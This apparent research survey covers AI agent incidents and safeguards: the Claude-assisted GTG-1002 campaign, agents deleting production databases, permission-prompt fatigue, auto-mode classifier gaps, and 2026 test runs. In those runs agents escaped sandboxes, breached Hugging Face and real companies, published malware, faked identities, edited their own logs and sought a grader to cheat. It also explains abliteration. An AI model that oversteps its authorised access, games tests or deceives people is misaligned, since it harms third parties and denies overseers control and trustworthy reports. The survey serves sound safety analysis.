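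Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as work. Someone who picks the target and approves the break-in issues few of the commands but makes most of the important decisions. Anthropic based its estimate on the number and pace of requests, which are a poor measure of how much those decisions mattered. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

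Outside experts questioned the account soon after Anthropic published it, as Ars Technica reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told CyberScoop that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attack. He also said that existing tools could already do what the report described. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray also complained of missing evidence. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who was alarmed by the attack that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

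LeCun's remark is about Anthropic's motives, not whether the attack happened. The missing evidence is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check the attribution to China or the 80% to 90% figure. Beaumont's point about existing tools is compatible with Anthropic's report, which acknowledges that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software. Anthropic says the new part is that a model ran those tools in sequence with little supervision.

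Later misuse follows the same pattern, although the evidence still comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Reuters, most of them used AI to carry out or coordinate the work, often with people overseeing it. CyberScoop reports that one was a Russian-aligned campaign against more than 20 organizations. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the users of 67.3% of these accounts had made attack tools with AI. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than those it missed.

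### Databases deleted with no attacker

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides online programming tools. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted his production database, which held the application's live data.

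It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which many news stories repeated. A model produces such an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation isn't reliable evidence of why the agent deleted the data.

No technical limit separated development from production, so the agent could write to the live database while it was still building the application. Only its instructions protected the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Tom's Hardware quotes him saying that Replit had begun separating the development and production databases automatically. The company also improved its system for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

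A similar case in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the hosting company, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

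Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. He wrote that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make clear which kind to choose. Either way, a token created for a minor task gave access to everything in the Railway account.

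Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the database, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. Railway had separate backups off site and later recovered all the data. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for those requests, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

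### An instruction or a credential?

Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". His agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The version the agent later quoted applied only to git, a program that tracks changes to code, and did not mention databases. An instruction can therefore fail because the model doesn't follow it or because its author didn't foresee the situation.

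If a model's credential doesn't give it access to production, the production database rejects its requests no matter what the model writes. The table compares several guardrails in the PocketOS case.

| Guardrail | Effect on the deletion | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to run destructive commands | None: the agent had one and deleted the data anyway | Easy to add, but depends on the model |
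| A token that works only in the test environment | Railway should have rejected the request | Someone has to create and manage separate tokens |
| A sandbox that hides files outside the project | Might have kept the agent from finding the token | No help if the token was inside the project |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Crane could have undone it | Doesn't prevent theft of data |

Narrow credentials protect production only if the agent can't find broader ones. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar behavior by agents its own staff used, including one that ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Teams that want a firm limit therefore have to keep production credentials off the computer where the agent works, or put the agent in a sandbox where it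 can't read them.

Some jobs need production access, such as releasing a new version or investigating a fault that occurs only on the live system. A credential that can read but not delete would be enough for many investigations. For a release, the agent can prepare the change and a person or a fixed program can apply it. These restrictions take more work to set up than an instruction in a system prompt, which is probably why small companies often rely on the instruction.

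### Why people stop reading permission prompts

Coding tools also rely on the user to stop dangerous actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file. In plan mode, it reads the project and proposes changes without making them. Bypass mode skips the prompts, while auto mode mostly replaces them with a classifier. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that a project's settings files can't put a user into bypass or auto mode, so a downloaded project can't loosen these guardrails by itself.

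Users approve almost every command a model asks to run. Anthropic first reported that they accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command, though they may simply be rejecting bad engineering.

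Anthropic tested users' attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so programmers may be more careful with their company's database. But the lower rate later in sessions fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

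Fatigue also leads people to turn prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Clearer prompts would help, but would take longer to read.

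Tools that learn from past approvals could make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which covers how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission for future actions. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

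An agent can work freely inside a sandbox, which reduces the number of prompts without relying on the user's attention. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that someone has to configure the sandbox correctly for this to work. Anthropic also describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new tool must be configured and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. A programmer who has to fix the sandbox several times a day has a strong reason to turn it off.

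### What automatic approval catches and misses

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent act without constant approval prompts, but still limits what it can do. Tools that only read files run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse. A classifier checks most other actions in two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reviews those blocks to remove false alarms. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

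After a block, the agent tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval returns. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and later for the remaining plans.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks that made the user's goal clear but left the limits unclear, such as how much the agent should delete. The table shows their results beside Anthropic's.

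| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 actions by staff's agents | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: 160 actions that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
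| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions that changed something | 81.0% | – |

The tests differ too much for the rates to contradict one another. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks, which are probably rarer in ordinary use, and they tested a version from early 2026. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Both sets of results, however, show the same weakness in judging what the user has authorized. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of the code) may mean only the copies on their own computer. If the agent also deletes the shared copies, the classifier has to decide whether the request covered them. Ji and colleagues built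 their tasks around this kind of uncertainty.

They also found that the classifier never saw 36.8% of the actions, which were edits inside the project folder. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. On tasks that involved cleaning up old files and records, auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. Version control can undo many edits, but it can't reverse their effects on a live system.

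Low error rates can still produce many false alarms, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would stop about eight of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. Most users would probably accept this if a false alarm only required another attempt, but a security team might not if it had to investigate all 48 blocked actions.

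Whether auto mode makes a user safer depends on what it replaces. It is clearly safer than bypass mode. It also did much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, although the company did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked there. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some of that difference may be because users chose their own modes and used manual approval for riskier work.

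Outside testers have checked parts of the system at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the share of these attacks that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned a test of resistance to prompt injection and published strong results, but Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "lethal trifecta", asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

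### Do coding agents refuse harmful requests?

Refusals arguably matter more in a coding agent than in a chatbot. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) argues that a chatbot returns text when it complies with a harmful request, while a coding model can return a working attack program. But many test sets mix requests for harmful software with requests to explain a technique, so their average refusal rates don't show how often a model would write the software.

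*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 test sets from 2023 to 2025. One of them, RedCode, runs the agent's code in a sandbox, so it can distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt. The RedCode tests covered 19 models, including the GPT-4 family. Agents refused risky operations on the operating system more often than requests involving faulty code, and they refused requests written in code more often than those in ordinary language. When models complied with requests for malware, the more capable ones produced more effective malware. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for deciding what newer tests should measure.

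Guardrails can interfere with security research. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested five agents on finding flaws in mobile apps and building demonstrations of them. Anthropic's guardrails blocked the two Claude Code agents in 66 runs. One of the five agents had refusals in 21 of 52 runs that involved a malicious app but in only 3 of 44 that involved a remote attacker. The agent was looking for flaws in both cases, so the kind of attack it had to demonstrate seems to have made a large difference.

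Blocks like these also make an agent's abilities harder to measure. When a guardrail stopped the agent from building a demonstration, the researchers recorded a failure. A low score could therefore mean either that the agent couldn't find the flaws or that a guardrail kept it from demonstrating them.

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) provides further evidence on hidden intent, from tests of agents that operate phones. GPT-5.4 refused 51.3% of harassment tasks and 41.7% of fraud tasks. Other commercial agents reacted mostly to open threats and personal attacks, and rarely refused when an ordinary-looking action concealed the harm. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large open-weight model, refused only 2.2% of the misuse tasks at the first step. Refusal rates were much higher when agents attempted the whole task, perhaps because later steps revealed more of its purpose. The tasks did not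 involve coding, but the GTG-1002 attackers also relied on steps that looked harmless on their own.

### The case for allowing security work

Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers misused in Claude are also crucial for defence. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 campaign. A security team may need an agent to search the team's network for weaknesses, test whether a flaw is real and examine malicious software. If the agent refuses, the team loses time, while a determined criminal can switch to another model.

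This argument is strongest for finding and repairing flaws, where a block leaves known software exposed. It is weaker for long, automated operations against live networks, which fewer defenders need and which can do great damage if the user's story is false. The operators of both 2025 campaigns claimed to be doing authorized testing, so a developer can't rely on that claim alone. When Murray bluntly asked Claude Code for a hacking program, it refused, but the GTG-1002 operators got much further by claiming to be defenders.

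Vetted access gives the developer more evidence than the user's own claims. The developer could also ask for proof that the customer controls the systems they want to test, which is harder to fake than a job title in a prompt.

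## What did AI agents do when they reached real systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that AI agents had acted against real organizations or people during cybersecurity tests. The agents broke into the systems of at least four organizations, published malicious software and tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, although nobody had asked them to attack these targets.

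All the incidents in the table happened in tests, although some of the models were also publicly available. The testers had turned off some of the guardrails in every case, so the incidents are weak evidence of how a released product would behave. They are stronger evidence about the sandboxes, network limits and monitoring that the testers still relied on, several of which failed.

| Test and model | Guardrails | Internet access | What the agents did | Who noticed, and when |
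|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Classifiers and other product guardrails off, sandbox on | Not intended: agents exploited a flaw to get it | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code | Hugging Face, which announced it on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training in place | Not intended: left open by mistake | Took a company's credentials and reached its database | Anthropic, on July 24, while reviewing past tests |
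| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Same | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems | Same |
| Anthropic: a research model | Same | Same | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | Same |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers off, sandbox on | Intended | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people | AISI's security team, on July 28 |

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

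Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model it had trained to be highly persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work to see what the models could do without them.

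The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could download software packages from a server inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 8 agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the public internet. They also found they could leave messages for one another on the server, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

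OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the main message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95% of the agents involved ran the research model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

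On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents combined stolen credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, agents ran code in 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

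The agents divided the work among themselves. Some specialised in one part of the attack, while others coordinated and handed out assignments. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it. Many stopped running at about the same time early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### What were the agents trying to achieve?

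Most of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve as intended. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit with the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce any flag without exploiting the program. Submitting one would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool one, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the supposed grader worked.

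Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main motive was to get information about the grader or access to it. They had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as having this motive and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. When assigning each agent a single main motive, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report instead describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

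The difference is mostly one of emphasis, since at least 86 of the 100 agents had both reasons, and the researchers did not check the classifications closely. But it matters for prevention, because keeping test answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' interest in how OpenAI was grading them.

Neither report suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents noted in their written reasoning, which outside researchers read later, that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the models might not have considered their behavior cheating.

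These objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none did. One agent justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

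The message board had an effect similar to prompt injection, because agents followed assignments from a source that no user or developer had authorized. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the improvised board.

Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own commands. The researchers found altered entries in at least 96 records, about 7% of the total. All the alterations were small experiments, apparently aimed at a grader the agents imagined rather than at human reviewers. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors, but the outside researchers found false outputs in the records OpenAI gave them. OpenAI and the researchers may be referring to different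 logs. Either way, a monitor that relies on an agent's record of its actions needs a second source that the agent can't edit.

The outside investigation was unpaid and had unusual access, but it wasn't fully independent. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers had six days on site and more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and expect that others remain.

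### The warnings before the attack

Two months earlier, in late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an earlier message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents took administrator control of the package server. A security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.

The server failed under the agents' activity on July 4. OpenAI discovered the compromise, rebuilt the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the public internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders handling incidents did not yet understand why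 the message board mattered.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led to a new investigation. A day later, the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

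OpenAI discovered what the agents had done 12 days after they first reached the public internet. Monitoring was in place throughout and raised alerts in June and early July. The weak point was deciding how to respond to alerts, which a more sensitive detector would not have fixed.

### Anthropic's models and a connection left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it has the chance, because Anthropic did not report how often Claude came across one and left it alone.

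Irregular, an outside testing partner, supplied the environments for all six runs. Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environments were connected to the internet, so Claude could reach it without breaking out of them.

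Three models were involved, and each reacted differently to signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target in four runs and found a real company with the same name online. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
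- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that company to get further into its systems. Early on, the model's reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
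- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it worked out that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped without prompting.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so some went unnoticed for about three months. The first two companies Anthropic got in touch with had not detected the intrusions either.

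Anthropic's view of the cause has become less favourable to its models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which training doesn't make a model behave as intended. The false statement in the prompt supports the July view, since a model told that every target is fictional has little reason to hold back. But it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying a system as real. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

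### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and July 28.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, so they weren't independent events. An agent had also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately had found a shared place to communicate.

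In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

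A maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI's sandbox protected its other internal systems, which no agent tried to attack, but it could not protect anyone outside because it had an open route to the internet.

The activity came to light when general security monitoring raised an alert about data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI ended the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody was using a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

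Mistakes in some task prompts had led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking outside systems, because it assumed safety training made such instructions unnecessary.

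### Would a released product do this?

The main objection to drawing wider conclusions is that the testers created unusually favourable conditions for an attack. They told the agents to hack something and turned off the classifiers that would have intervened. Some agents had impossible tasks and far more time than a customer could buy, and Anthropic's models had false information about where they were. An assistant that books flights or edits a spreadsheet doesn't start under any of these conditions.

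The companies' own tests support the objection. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In some experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the models ran with a released product's system prompt and software. OpenAI also says that a second model that reviews commands in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says the guardrails on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing.

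Nobody outside these companies has confirmed the claims about their product guardrails. OpenAI calls its results preliminary, and the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of guardrails from their investigation. It is also easier for a filter to catch an attack that has already happened than one nobody has seen. Even a hundredfold reduction, applied evenly to the 700 attackers, would have left about seven. A group that small might never have organised itself, but a single agent found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

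The objection also applies less to the guardrails that were still in use. OpenAI was relying on its sandbox and network limits to contain agents whose classifiers it had turned off. Customers use the same kinds of limits around coding agents, usually with fewer security staff to watch them. Anthropic and Irregular both failed to notice an open connection, a configuration mistake that any company could make. GPT-5.6 Sol and the three Claude models were not "helpful-only" versions and still had their safety training, yet most of the agents that recognised a problem carried on.

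In all three sets of incidents, agents that could not finish a task as intended looked for another way and used whatever access they found. The Cursor agent at PocketOS did much the same when a login failed during ordinary work unrelated to hacking. An agent can therefore exceed its limits without an offensive goal, though such a goal probably makes the results more harmful.

Some customers, such as vetted security teams with looser cyber guardrails, work under conditions close to those of the tests. For them, the incidents are a fairly direct warning to limit an agent's network access. For most other users, the incidents show what could happen if several guardrails failed together, but not how likely that is.

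### Are newer models more careful?

Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped when it recognised that it was on the real internet. Anthropic considers this a hopeful sign but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios. The newest model stopped only after it had broken in, and this was a single run, so it might not stop every time.

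A later AISI test suggests the opposite. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in an entirely simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks plant malicious code in software that others install.

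In OpenAI's own office-like tests, by contrast, Astra tried to get around restrictions much less often than Sol. The results are compatible because OpenAI counted attempts and AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model can try less often but still succeed more. The settings also differed, and a model may be more careful in an office task than in a hacking exercise. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model needs less containment just because it behaves better in everyday work.

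### What changed, and which pauses have ended

OpenAI has removed or narrowed outside network access across its research systems and runs high-risk code in more strongly isolated environments. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This change addresses the failure in June more directly than the new detectors do. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though again only OpenAI has tested this claim.

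Anthropic is expanding its monitoring of test records and its checks on outside vendors. It has added a pre-release test that recreates the situation in which its models went wrong, using a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is introducing monitors that can block an action as it happens. Both organizations said they were working with METR on independent reviews. When Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on August 31, the review of Anthropic's incidents was still being planned.

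The companies also paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, and it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By September 1, most of that training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests had also resumed by then, but Gizmodo noted that the company had given no end date for its pause on external ones.

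OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*. That pause ended, but OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

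OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional guardrails. By early October it had not announced a restart and had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

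## Who removes or loosens guardrails after release, and why?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, often within minutes, and the company that trained it can't undo the change. Users who do this mostly want fewer refusals. Developers of closed models keep control of their guardrails but sometimes loosen them, for example by rewriting a system prompt. Their reasons are harder to establish, and critics often infer them from the results.

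### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model's knowledge of chemistry or programming is spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Refusal training changes comparatively little of what the model has learned, so its refusals depend on a small part of that learning. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and found that a single pattern in each model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused. When they suppressed the pattern, the models answered harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities.

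People who make this change permanent call it "abliteration". The altered model answers plain requests, so the user doesn't have to disguise them as they would in a jailbreak. The user also runs the model on their own computer, so there is no account to close, and no classifier or monitor unless they install one.

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how much skill it takes to remove a model's guardrails. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times reprint of their investigation, reports that the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to requests about a chemical attack and card theft, and wrote stories describing child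 sexual abuse.

Tech Against Terrorism, a London group, tested 134 models and scored them from 0 to 100, with a high score meaning that a model consistently refuses to help with terrorism. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 after. Every abliterated model in the study failed. Unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so their weakness was less in their original training than in how easily others could change them.

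These tests measured whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone carry out an attack. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and removing its refusals doesn't add to its knowledge. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The risk grows as open-weight models become more capable, and the organization says some abliterated versions are only months behind the leading models.

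### How many altered models exist?

The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had 13 million downloads. Both figures are his own count. The download figure doesn't measure the number of users, since one person may download several versions and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, misread the 3,500 figure as the number of models the tool works on.

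Other counts differ because they measure different things. TecnoAndroid's *AI* reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories there in late September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without guardrails. A repository can hold a copy of another model in a different format, and an advertisement doesn't prove that the alteration worked. Some of the altered models that Yu and colleagues tested still refused most unsafe requests.

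How quickly guardrails are removed may matter more than how many altered copies exist. Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular models appear online less than three days after release. One abliteration tool's author says he removed the guardrails from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a week after releasing an open-weight model will probably be too late to prevent altered copies.

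### Why people remove them

Some people want forbidden material, but preferring an uncensored model isn't evidence that someone plans to do harm. In October 2026, the YouTuber PewDiePie released Ajax, an altered version of a small Alibaba model that can search the web and handle email on a home computer. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports that he removed its refusals in order to offer a "freer, less restricted AI experience", and that he also stressed privacy. He said he drew the line at harming people, though Tom's Hardware found it unclear what limits the model had.

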